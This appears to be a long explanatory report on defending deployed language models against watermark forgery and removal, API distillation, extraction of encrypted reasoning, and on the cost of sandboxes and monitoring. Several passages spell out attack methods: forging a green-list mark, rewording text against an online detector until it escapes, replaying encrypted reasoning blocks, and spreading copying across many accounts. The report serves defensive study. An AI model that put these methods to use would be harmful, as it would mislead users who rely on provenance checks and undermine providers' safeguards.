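A forger can imitate the watermark without recovering the key, by comparing a large amount of marked text with ordinary writing to learn which words the watermark makes more likely after particular words. Suppose the forger learns 30% of the green lists that a 200-token text will use, and picks a green word each time one of them applies. That gives 60 green tokens, and about half of the other 140 will be green by chance, which adds 70. The total is 130, the same as in the genuine example, so z is again about 4.2.

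Longer contexts make forgery harder, because the forger must see the same sequence of words many times to learn what usually follows. They also make the watermark more fragile, because a single edit disturbs more of the tokens after it.

An even simpler forgery requires no statistics. Someone can take a genuine 400-token answer about a medicine and change "is safe for children" to "is unsafe for children". Light editing leaves most of the watermark in place, so the detector will still link the text to the model. Making a watermark more robust to small edits also makes it more likely to survive this one. A watermark shows that the model was involved somewhere in the text, but it can't confirm that the model wrote any particular sentence. To confirm that, a provider would need to keep a copy of the answer or sign its exact wording, and a signature would fail after even a harmless change.

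### Detecting a mark without the key

A forger first has to know that a model's text is watermarked, which is hard to establish from outside. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. The test has the model complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random choice from four words, using ten openings and nine digits. If the preceding tokens steer the choice, the model should choose the same word more often for a given digit, whatever the opening.

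Ten versions of the test found no watermark. Desyatirikov showed one possible reason on a small local model. SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked when the preceding tokens have already occurred. If the software checks for repeats in the prompt as well as the answer, copying digits from the prompt turns the watermark off where the test looks for it. The watermark remains active elsewhere, but asking more questions doesn't help the test detect it.

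A new version avoided this by giving the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asking it to write the number without them. The share of answers using Fable's most common word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were still unmarked. The planned verdict was still "inconclusive" because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points in a similar test, so a large variation alone doesn't prove a watermark is present.

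Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the two previously unmarked models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, to its list of marked models. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points with no refusals, and its pattern closely matched Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation for the matching patterns. If so, a forger who learned one Claude model's preferences could probably use them to imitate another's mark.

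### Who holds the key and who may use the detector

The provider normally keeps the key, because anyone who has it can forge or remove the mark. A provider that gave each customer a different key could also trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, and the published SynthID-Text method doesn't encode such information. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can show whether a provider uses separate keys, so only an audit of the keys could.

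A provider can let others check texts without sharing the key by running the detector as an online service. However, attackers can also use the service to test their work before using it. Suppose each rewording of an essay has a 5% chance of escaping detection, independently of the others. By the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts, someone who can check 20 versions has about a 64% chance of finding one that escapes detection, and someone who can check 100 has a chance above 99%. A forger can also use the service to check whether the detector accepts a fake as watermarked.

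A detector that returns an exact score helps an attacker even more than one that returns only yes or no, because the attacker can change one word at a time and keep only the changes that lower the score. However, outside researchers need scores to measure how well the watermark works, so Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release them. They mention giving scores only to accredited organisations as one compromise.

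These attacks are the reason to rate-limit the detector. A limit of ten checks a day slows down an attacker who needs a hundred, but it also hinders a university with thousands of essays to check. As with the model's own API, the limit has to be tied to a login.

So far, providers have mostly restricted who can use their detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI is admitting only approved researchers and expert organisations at first, partly because its detector has limited reliability.

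Google and OpenAI are both more open with their detectors for other media than for text. UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту* reports that anyone can now use Google's detector for images, video and audio, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checker for images and audio. An image has far more data than a piece of text in which to hide a mark, and the mark can survive cropping and compression.

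Some experimental text watermarks use a secret key to add the mark and a public key to detect it. Anyone could then check a text on their own computer without being able to forge the mark from scratch. But an attacker could also test as many rewordings as they liked, with no provider to count the attempts.

Keeping the detector closed makes a false accusation harder to contest. A student whose essay is flagged may not be allowed to run the detector, and can't find out how the provider chose its threshold. Any appeal depends on the company whose tool produced the result. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for published error rates and an appeals process that doesn't rely on the provider alone. Until those exist, a school can treat a positive result as a reason to look at the student's drafts and talk to them, but not as proof of cheating.

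## Which defences stop a model being copied through its API?

Anyone who can buy answers from a model can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Rate limits restrict how many answers each account can collect, and account checks make accounts harder to get. Query detectors look for questions typical of copying, and a watermark in the answers may leave a trace in the copied model. None of these can stop distillation completely, because the copier wants the same answers the provider sells to everyone, but they can make it slower and more expensive.

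### Why providers object

The commercial objection to copying is that a competitor can acquire a model's abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts more weight on safety and national security. A copy may learn the original's abilities without its refusals. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a model's harmless answers about finding and fixing software flaws can also teach skills that are useful for attacks to a second model, which may have no safeguards. Anthropic adds that copying helps Chinese companies close a gap that US export controls on chips are meant to preserve.

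Some distillation is authorised. CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes uses that the developer authorises from copying that may leave out the safety measures.

That line is mostly set by contract. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each treated the copying they detected as a breach of their terms of service. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute, think a trade-secret claim over such copying is very unlikely to succeed under current law. They think the use of false identities to get around access limits raises a more serious legal question.

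Many developers have broken the rules on distillation or come close to it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the open Olmo models, calls distillation from closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Olmo itself learned partly from closed models, and Elon Musk's company xAI turned out to have distilled from OpenAI's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that when US agencies accused Chinese companies of such attacks in September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

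### The campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
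| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

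Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI offered less evidence for a similar accusation in September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract the normally hidden reasoning that its models write before answering. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted about 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts.

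OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also didn't publish a success rate (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*), so the 16,000 requests can only be counted as attempts. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

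In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

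Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. They also say DeepSeek used the data to train its R1 model, which it had released in early 2025. The errors don't refute the general accusation, but they are reason for caution about the advisory's claims about which model learned from which.

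### What a limit on each account could have caught

If 24,000 accounts generated a little over 16 million exchanges, each generated fewer than 700 on average. The peak of the OpenAI campaign comes to about four requests per user. Two other reports give the length of the activity. *28.8 Million Claude Queries*, an Exit Fund Weekly newsletter, describes another accusation by Anthropic, which covers 45 days. Tom's Hardware reports a ten-day period in which Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude through a proxy network.

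| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of Claude reported in February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | under 700 |
| Suspected copying of Claude over 45 days | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Requests Moonshot passed to Claude over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56, or 6 a day |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning over two days | about 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4, or 2 a day |

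None of these averages would look unusual for a paying customer. A programmer's agent that calls the model 40 times in one session exceeds the 26 requests a day in the second row. Anthropic now allows 4,000 requests a minute on its lowest standard tier for Fable 5, so one account could send 700 in about 11 seconds.

A much tighter limit would mainly have delayed the copying. If each account could make only 100 requests a day, 24,000 accounts could still make 2.4 million a day and reach 16 million within a week. Any developer with a busy product would use up the same limit within hours.

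However, some accounts can be much busier than the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, each account made at least 3,400 on average, about five times the average for all three companies. Suppose that 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts had made 10,000 requests each and the other 23,000 about 260 each. A total limit of 1,000 requests per account would then have blocked 9 million of the 16 million requests. The copier could respond by moving work to less busy accounts, and Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts share traffic in a way that suggested this kind of balancing.

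A per-account limit could therefore have caught careless copiers and forced careful ones to get more accounts. Extra accounts cost money and give investigators more links to find, such as a shared payment card. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for patterns that a simple cap misses, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions used far more than their price suggests. Their three recommended immediate actions do not include lowering rate limits.

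### Recognising a copier's questions

A query detector examines the content of accounts' requests rather than their number. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

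*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in October in a benchmark of six copying methods and ten defences. Each copier could see only the text of the answers. To compare the copying methods, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the original and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the student that learned from it. To compare the defences, they used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a student with 7 billion parameters. Most tests allowed 1,000 queries, and some compared 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

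Three of the methods show what a detector has to deal with:

- SeqKD takes questions from a fixed collection, which includes real conversations and standard test questions, and trains the student directly on the answers.
- SODA uses the same questions, but trains the student to prefer the original's answers to its own.
- QEDKS starts with a few questions and expands them with templates and follow-ups.

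The team set up three detectors using batches of ordinary queries, then tested them on new batches of ordinary and copying queries. Two of the detectors recognised the QEDKS batches, whose generated questions differed from normal traffic. The fixed SeqKD questions were largely indistinguishable from ordinary use. A copier can therefore avoid detection by collecting questions people really ask. This needn't weaken the copy much, since SeqKD's student models averaged 61.1% across six standard tests, compared with 59.1% for QEDKS.

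Detection is harder still in a live service, because an account that sends four requests doesn't provide enough text to test. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can compare their questions with normal traffic. DeepSeek's accounts made this easier by sharing payment methods and sending identical patterns at coordinated times. Resellers make it harder by mixing in other customers' requests. Zero data retention also removes the text an investigator would later compare.

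The benchmark also suggests that fewer queries do not always mean a worse copy. When the budget rose from 100 to 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same and SODA's rose slightly, while two other methods became less accurate. The SeqKD and SODA students' answers also resembled the original model's much less at 10,000 queries than at 100. At the average rate in Anthropic's February case, 15 accounts would be enough to send 10,000 queries.

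Liu and colleagues' result shows that a provider can't assume that halving a copier's queries will halve what the copy learns. It doesn't show that a company could copy a leading model with 10,000 questions. The Llama student could follow instructions before the copying began, so much of its accuracy may have come from its earlier training. Companies that collected millions of exchanges were presumably after a wider range of skills, including long tasks with tools.

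### Answers that make poor training material

A provider can send a suspected copier answers that are less useful for training, instead of refusing to answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed changing how the original model picks its words, so that its written reasoning still leads to the right answer but is poor training data for a student model. In its tests on two sets of maths problems, student models trained on this reasoning did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary reasoning, even though the original model was equally accurate in both cases.

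In the October benchmark, protection depended on how the copier trained the student model. Antidistillation sampling made the QEDKS student worse but had little effect on the SeqKD or SODA students. A second defence gave mixed results, and a third, which rewrites the model's reasoning, was more consistent but did only modest damage. Liu and colleagues suggest that answers that spoil one kind of training may do little harm in another, because a training method like SODA turns them into a different kind of training material.

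NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly change their answers when they suspect distillation, but report that copiers run quality checks to detect these changes. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic chose a visible countermeasure for Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered requests flagged as distillation, and the user received a notice. A legitimate customer could then complain or rephrase the request, but a copier could also learn from the notice which requests were flagged.

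### Watermarks that pass to the copy

Watermarking may give the provider evidence of copying afterwards, but it doesn't reduce what a copier can collect. If the watermark makes the provider's model favour certain words after certain other words, a copy trained on enough of its text may learn that preference along with the model's knowledge. The provider can then prompt the suspect model and run the usual watermark detector on its output.

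The inherited pattern is likely to be weaker than the original. In the earlier green-list example, 65% of the tokens were green instead of 50%, and 200 tokens were enough for a score of 4.2. If a student model picks up a tenth of that bias, 51.5% of its tokens are green, so by the same square-root rule the detector needs 100 times as much text, or about 20,000 tokens. This isn't a serious obstacle if the provider can query the suspect model, because the provider can then generate as much text as it needs.

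A more serious problem is that the student may not learn the watermark at all. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks designed to pass to a copy. ADFP often left no signal, GINSEW showed up most clearly in the QEDKS student, and the Radioactivity score sometimes moved in the wrong direction after training on watermarked answers. A separate test for copying that didn't rely on watermarks also failed to rank the copies consistently above unrelated models. All three watermarks are research methods, so the results don't show how well the watermarks in Claude or ChatGPT would pass to a copy.

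Copiers can also rewrite the answers before training on them. The researchers tried paraphrasing the answers with a program called DIPPER and translating them into French and back. The student had clearly inherited a mark only with Radioactivity, so that was the only case where they could judge whether rewriting removed it. Both kinds of rewriting weakened the mark, and translation brought the score closer to that of a student trained on unmarked answers. But rewriting also made the copy worse.

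| Answers used to train the SeqKD student | Average accuracy | Similarity to the original's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Marked with Radioactivity | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated into French and back | 48.6% | 0.088 |

The watermark itself barely affected the copy. Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by about two percentage points, and translation lowered it by more than nine. Similarity to the original model fell more sharply in both cases, partly because the student learned from text that no longer sounded like that model's. Someone who wants a copy that can solve the same problems might accept the loss from paraphrasing, and could probably reduce it with a better paraphraser than DIPPER, which dates from 2023.

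Even a strong inherited mark wouldn't prove that a company had broken the rules. Its developers might have collected marked text from the web without opening an account with the provider, or trained on the output of another company's model that already carried the mark. To establish unauthorised copying, the provider would also want account records.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden

The latest defences protect a model's reasoning more than its answers. Reasoning is valuable training material because it shows how the model breaks down a problem, which the final answer may leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI both encrypt it, but the customer's software still has to handle the encrypted text, and copiers found a way to use that:

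1. The API sends the customer an answer and a block of encrypted reasoning.
2. When the conversation continues, the customer's software sends the block back so that the model can use its earlier reasoning.
3. A copier changes the earlier messages, or sends the block in a new conversation or to a weaker model.
4. The copier then tries to get the model to write out the reasoning. The provider's own system has decrypted the block for the model, so the copier doesn't need to break the encryption.

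In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which Tom's Hardware summarises, researchers used weaker models in this way against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. The attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of the repairs, in which the API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a copier who is banned can't simply move a stored block to a new account.

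These checks are deterministic, so no wording can make a changed conversation match the old one. They don't stop a copier from persuading a model to reveal the reasoning it is producing for the current request; training and classifiers are needed to prevent that. The checks also affect honest developers, because many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing earlier messages with a summary, and some of these needed changes to keep working. Anthropic first applied the checks to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and later extended them to all API accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

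Hiding a model's reasoning may make a copy less capable, but a company can still train a useful copy without it. OpenAI studied the effect by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw only what a customer normally sees, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first student usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the second student did better.

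### What the reported improvements measure

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that copiers were taking 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* makes clear that the figure counts reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform. It excludes ordinary answers and any extraction that Anthropic didn't notice. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* raises the possibility that copiers also turned to other providers. The figure is still useful because it comes from real attacks by people who had reason to keep trying.

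On 20 November, OpenAI published results from an internal test in which six attacking models adapted their methods to the responses they received. It reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the success rate for attacks on reasoning the model was producing at the time fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

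A copier needs thousands of successes, so the expected yield matters more than the chance of succeeding once.

| Reasoning the attacker wants | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts, original safeguards | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 5,400 | 20 |
| From the current request | 2,290 | 90 |

The defence cuts an attacker's best yield from 5,400 to 90, a 60-fold reduction. The headline figure of 270-fold does not account for attackers switching to the method that works better once the defence is in place. A 60-fold reduction is still large, if real attackers do no better than the automated ones in the test.

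The lower yield also makes limits on each account more useful. Suppose a copier wants a million pieces of hidden reasoning and can make 700 attempts from each account. The copier needs about 2,600 accounts at a 54% success rate, but about 159,000 at 0.9%. Evading the cap was easy at the old rate but becomes a serious expense at the new one, provided the copier can't get accounts almost for free.

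### From a simple cap to a permanent programme

Keeping accounts scarce takes continuous work. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It later banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

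Banned users often come back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The case involved biology rather than distillation, but the platform used the same kind of resellers as distillers do. Its operator regained access within days of a ban and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

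Anthropic now also tries to make failed attempts to copy Claude expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, along with usage caps for persistent offenders and charges for some blocked requests. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that honest customers can also be charged for blocked requests. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and significant revenue. It doesn't know how long the defences will work against new methods.

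A provider acting alone sees only part of a copying campaign. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe companies that spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies. An account that sends a few requests to one provider may look innocent until another provider recognises its network address or payment pattern.

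## What does each defence cost to build and run?

The cost of a defence has four parts. *Installation* is the work of building it and fitting it into the system. *Computing* is the memory, processor time and delay it adds. *Upkeep* is the work of keeping it correct as tools, models and users change. *Friction* is the burden on legitimate users, such as an extra login step, an interrupted task or a worse answer. The other three parts can be large even when installation takes only an afternoon.

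### Basic controls

Authentication, rate limiting and logging are cheap to install because developers can set up each one once, at the gateway, for every application and model behind it. Many organisations can also connect the gateway to a login system and log store they already have. All three add very little computation. A token-bucket rate limiter needs only a little arithmetic per request, while a large model does billions of calculations for every token it writes.

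Most of the cost of rate limiting comes after setup, in staff time. A limit that suits people typing questions may be far too low once they start using agents, which can call the model 40 times in a session. Someone has to study the traffic and choose a new limit, then decide what to do about a department whose overnight job needs ten times as much. Each exception also needs an end date. Otherwise the higher limit stays in place after the job is finished, and anyone who steals the department's API key can use it.

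A badly set limit disrupts users' legitimate work. The ten-cent cap tested against denial-of-wallet attacks interrupted nine of 24 legitimate agent tasks. A rising budget largely solved this problem, but it needed extra software to confirm each milestone.

Authentication also needs regular work. Staff have to replace old and leaked keys, close the accounts of people who leave and repair the login software. Repairs can be a large job, since Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

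Log storage is cheap if the software doesn't save the same text repeatedly. In the earlier denial-of-wallet example, an agent session of 20 calls read 400,000 tokens, of which only about 40,000 were new. At about four bytes per token, logging every prompt in full takes 1.6 MB for that session, while saving each new piece of text once takes about 0.16 MB. At 10,000 sessions a day, full logging takes 16 GB a day and saving only new text takes about 1.6 GB.

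Reviewing alerts costs much more. Suppose a service handles a million harmless requests a day and its anomaly detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. At three minutes each, the 1,000 false alarms take 50 hours to check, which is a full day's work for six or seven people. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the work but miss more attacks.

### Memory and start-up time for sandboxes

A sandbox for light work needs little memory. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a container with a terminal, a file editor and Python. Each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Even 512 containers at peak would take about 100 GB, or 5% of a 2 TB machine's memory. The containers all shared one 1.1 GB disk image, and running the tools took less than 4% of the total time. They had internet access,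 so a company would still have to add egress control.

Starting a sandbox can keep users waiting. *SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 32 sandboxed tools, most of which started in 2–4 seconds, while the heaviest needed up to about 20 seconds. An operator can avoid the wait by keeping every sandbox running, but in the paper's test this took 80.6 GiB of memory at peak (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), compared with 40.4 GiB when sandboxes were started only on demand.

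SpecBox predicts which tool the agent will need and starts its sandbox early:

1. While the model is still writing, one program looks for words associated with each tool. Another compares the meaning of the text with each tool's purpose.
2. If either program finds a likely tool, SpecBox starts the sandbox.
3. While that tool runs, SpecBox uses records of past sessions to predict the next one. For example, agents often open a document after searching for papers.
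4. The tool itself does nothing until the model calls it, so a wrong guess wastes memory but can't send an email.

SpecBox reduced the total start-up delay in a session by a factor of 4.53 compared with starting sandboxes on demand. Peak memory was 49.4 GiB, about 39% less than with every sandbox always running. At the heaviest load, 99% of sessions had response times within 89 seconds, down from 257, although SpecBox also saved time by reusing earlier tool results.

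Choosing a sandbox too early or too late can lengthen the wait. When a single matching word was enough to start a sandbox, 20 of 100 runs started the wrong one and the average wait was 787 milliseconds. Requiring two words cut the errors to five and the wait to 323 milliseconds. Requiring three words cut the errors to three, but the evidence arrived so late that the wait rose to 622 milliseconds.

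### Sharing machines between sandboxes

Demanding tasks need much larger sandboxes. In *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent trying to speed up programs had a sandbox with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. The test machine had 56 cores and 112 GiB available, enough for only seven sandboxes if each kept its full share reserved. Most of that capacity would be idle, because an agent's sandbox has little to do while the model is writing. In one set of scientific tasks, average processor use with fixed shares was only 23%.

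TideSand puts more sandboxes on a machine than the machine can run at full power at once. It delays a tool call until enough cores are free. If memory runs short, it moves the contents of waiting sandboxes to disk and brings them back before their next call. It can also stop a few calls and rerun them later if demand jumps. With TideSand, the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as it did when each sandbox had a fixed share of its resources.

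Simply overfilling the machine also increases throughput, but it slows some calls unpredictably, which matters when an agent is measuring how fast a program runs. When the team re-scored identical finished programs, overfilling raised their scores by 77% on average, while TideSand lowered them by 4%.

Sandboxes can make up a large part of an agent's running costs. Li and colleagues put the sandbox share on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 computer tasks at 16.4% with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The share grows as models get cheaper, because the price of ordinary processor time has barely changed. However, these figures overstate the cost of security. An agent that compiles and tests code needs a computer even without a sandbox, and the study compared ways of sharing sandboxes, so it doesn't show how much isolation adds to the cost.

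Stricter isolation can cost more, as with IsolateGPT, which roughly doubled the time for tasks involving several apps.

### Why the policy can cost more than the computing

Software can copy containers automatically, but people have to decide what each tool may do: which files it can open, which addresses it can contact, which credentials it can use and whose account it can act in. A company with 30 tools has at least 120 such decisions to make, and must revisit them when a tool changes. For example, if a supplier moves its service to a new address, the old rule blocks legitimate work until someone updates it.

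A rule that is too strict leads to complaints and requests for exceptions, as a low rate limit does, while one that is too loose can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Anthropic approved its own domain by adding one entry to a list, but needed a new proxy to fix the resulting leak.

Rules like CaMeL's, which depend on where each piece of data came from, take even more work. Every new tool adds to this work, and cheaper memory doesn't reduce it.

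### Who can add a watermark, and how much it slows the model

Only whoever runs the software that picks each token can add the usual kind of watermark. A firm that rents a model through an API usually receives only the finished text, so it depends on the provider's watermark, if there is one.

The firm could instead mark the text after the model generates it, for example by replacing words with synonyms. This works with closed models but adds delay, may need a second model and can change the meaning (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*).

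For an organisation that controls the software, how much a watermark slows generation depends heavily on the implementation. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (Ceppi and Sanchez, 2026) tested watermarks on a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 128-token answers on one graphics card. SynthID-Text added 0.6% to 4.4% to the generation time, and the paper's own green-list method added less than 1%. An older green-list program added 57% for a single request and 869% for 16 simultaneous requests.

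The older program was slow because it shuffled the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens to choose the green ones. In the version tested, the green list also depended on the candidate token, so the program repeated the shuffle for each of the 40 most likely candidates at every step. Ceppi and Sanchez replaced the shuffle with a separate random draw for each token, which a graphics card can do for many tokens at once. Detection was equally accurate with both methods.

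Other features can bring the delay back. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) reports up to 15% more delay for a method that drafts several continuations to protect quality. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the released code for two watermarks that carry a hidden message and found substantial delays that did not shrink when the server handled many requests together. According to *Adaptive Co-Serving LLM Watermarking on Modern Inference Engines* (2026), part of the problem is that researchers have developed watermarks separately from the software that serves models.

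Watermarking conflicts with *speculative sampling*, a common way to speed up a model in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues designed one method that keeps the watermark easy to detect but may slow the system down, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

### What a watermark does to the text

With the green-list method, a larger bonus for green tokens makes the mark easier to detect but the writing less natural. Ceppi and Sanchez measured the effect on the writing with *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder for another model to predict. Unmarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4. The table gives their results for the original method with half the vocabulary green.

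| Bonus δ | Average detection score z | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 6.6 |

Raising the watermark's bonus from 2 to 5 less than doubles the detection score but quadruples the increase in perplexity. However, *MarkTune* (2025) warns that measures like perplexity don't reliably predict how well a watermarked model performs real tasks.

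Watermarked text can be fluent and still contain errors, such as a wrong date. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with text that contained the answers, and compared watermarked with unwatermarked replies. All six watermarks they tested, including a version of SynthID, lowered factual accuracy. With the green-list method, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

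A watermark can cause an error in two ways: it can favour a wrong token directly, or it can change an earlier word and so alter everything that follows. In one example, the source says a meeting is on May 12. The watermarked answer begins with "session" instead of "meeting", which leads the model to give less weight to the source, and "May 21" becomes more likely than the correct date.

The result is surprising for a non-distortionary watermark, because a method that keeps the probability of every complete answer the same on average over all keys should also keep average accuracy the same. Accuracy could still fall with a particular key, or if the tested version doesn't fully meet that condition. Google's live test found no significant change in user ratings, but users may not notice a wrong date, so the test doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

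Two fixes together removed about 90% of the loss at a setting that detected 90% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. The first leaves names, numbers and other factual tokens unmarked. The second makes the model give more weight to the relevant facts in its source and requires access to the model's internal calculations.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found lower truthfulness on four models with two kinds of watermark. Generating two or four answers and keeping the one with the best automatic score recovered much of the loss, but it means generating two or four times as much text.

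Watermarks need upkeep for as long as anyone may want to check old text. Phan and colleagues advise providers to record when they used each key, detector and model version. Suppose a provider has changed its key nine times and checks each essay against all ten keys. If each check wrongly flags one human-written essay in 10,000, the ten together wrongly flag about one in 1,000.

### Ratings of effort

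Few studies compare the engineering effort of different defences. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest. It reviews 36 studies and incidents and rates 21 kinds of protection against prompt injection, four of which are close to sandboxing or logging.

| Protection | Deployment effort | Maintenance effort | Effect on usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an agent's actions in a sandbox | high | low | high |
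| Giving an agent only the tools it needs at each step | high | medium | medium |
| Isolating sensitive data from the model | medium | high | low |
| Monitoring behaviour for unusual actions | high | medium | low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements against stated criteria, not results from experiments or records of working hours. Deployment effort is high if a defence needs a redesign or retraining. Maintenance effort is low if new features and attacks don't affect the defence, medium if it needs changes for new features, and high if it needs changes for new attacks.

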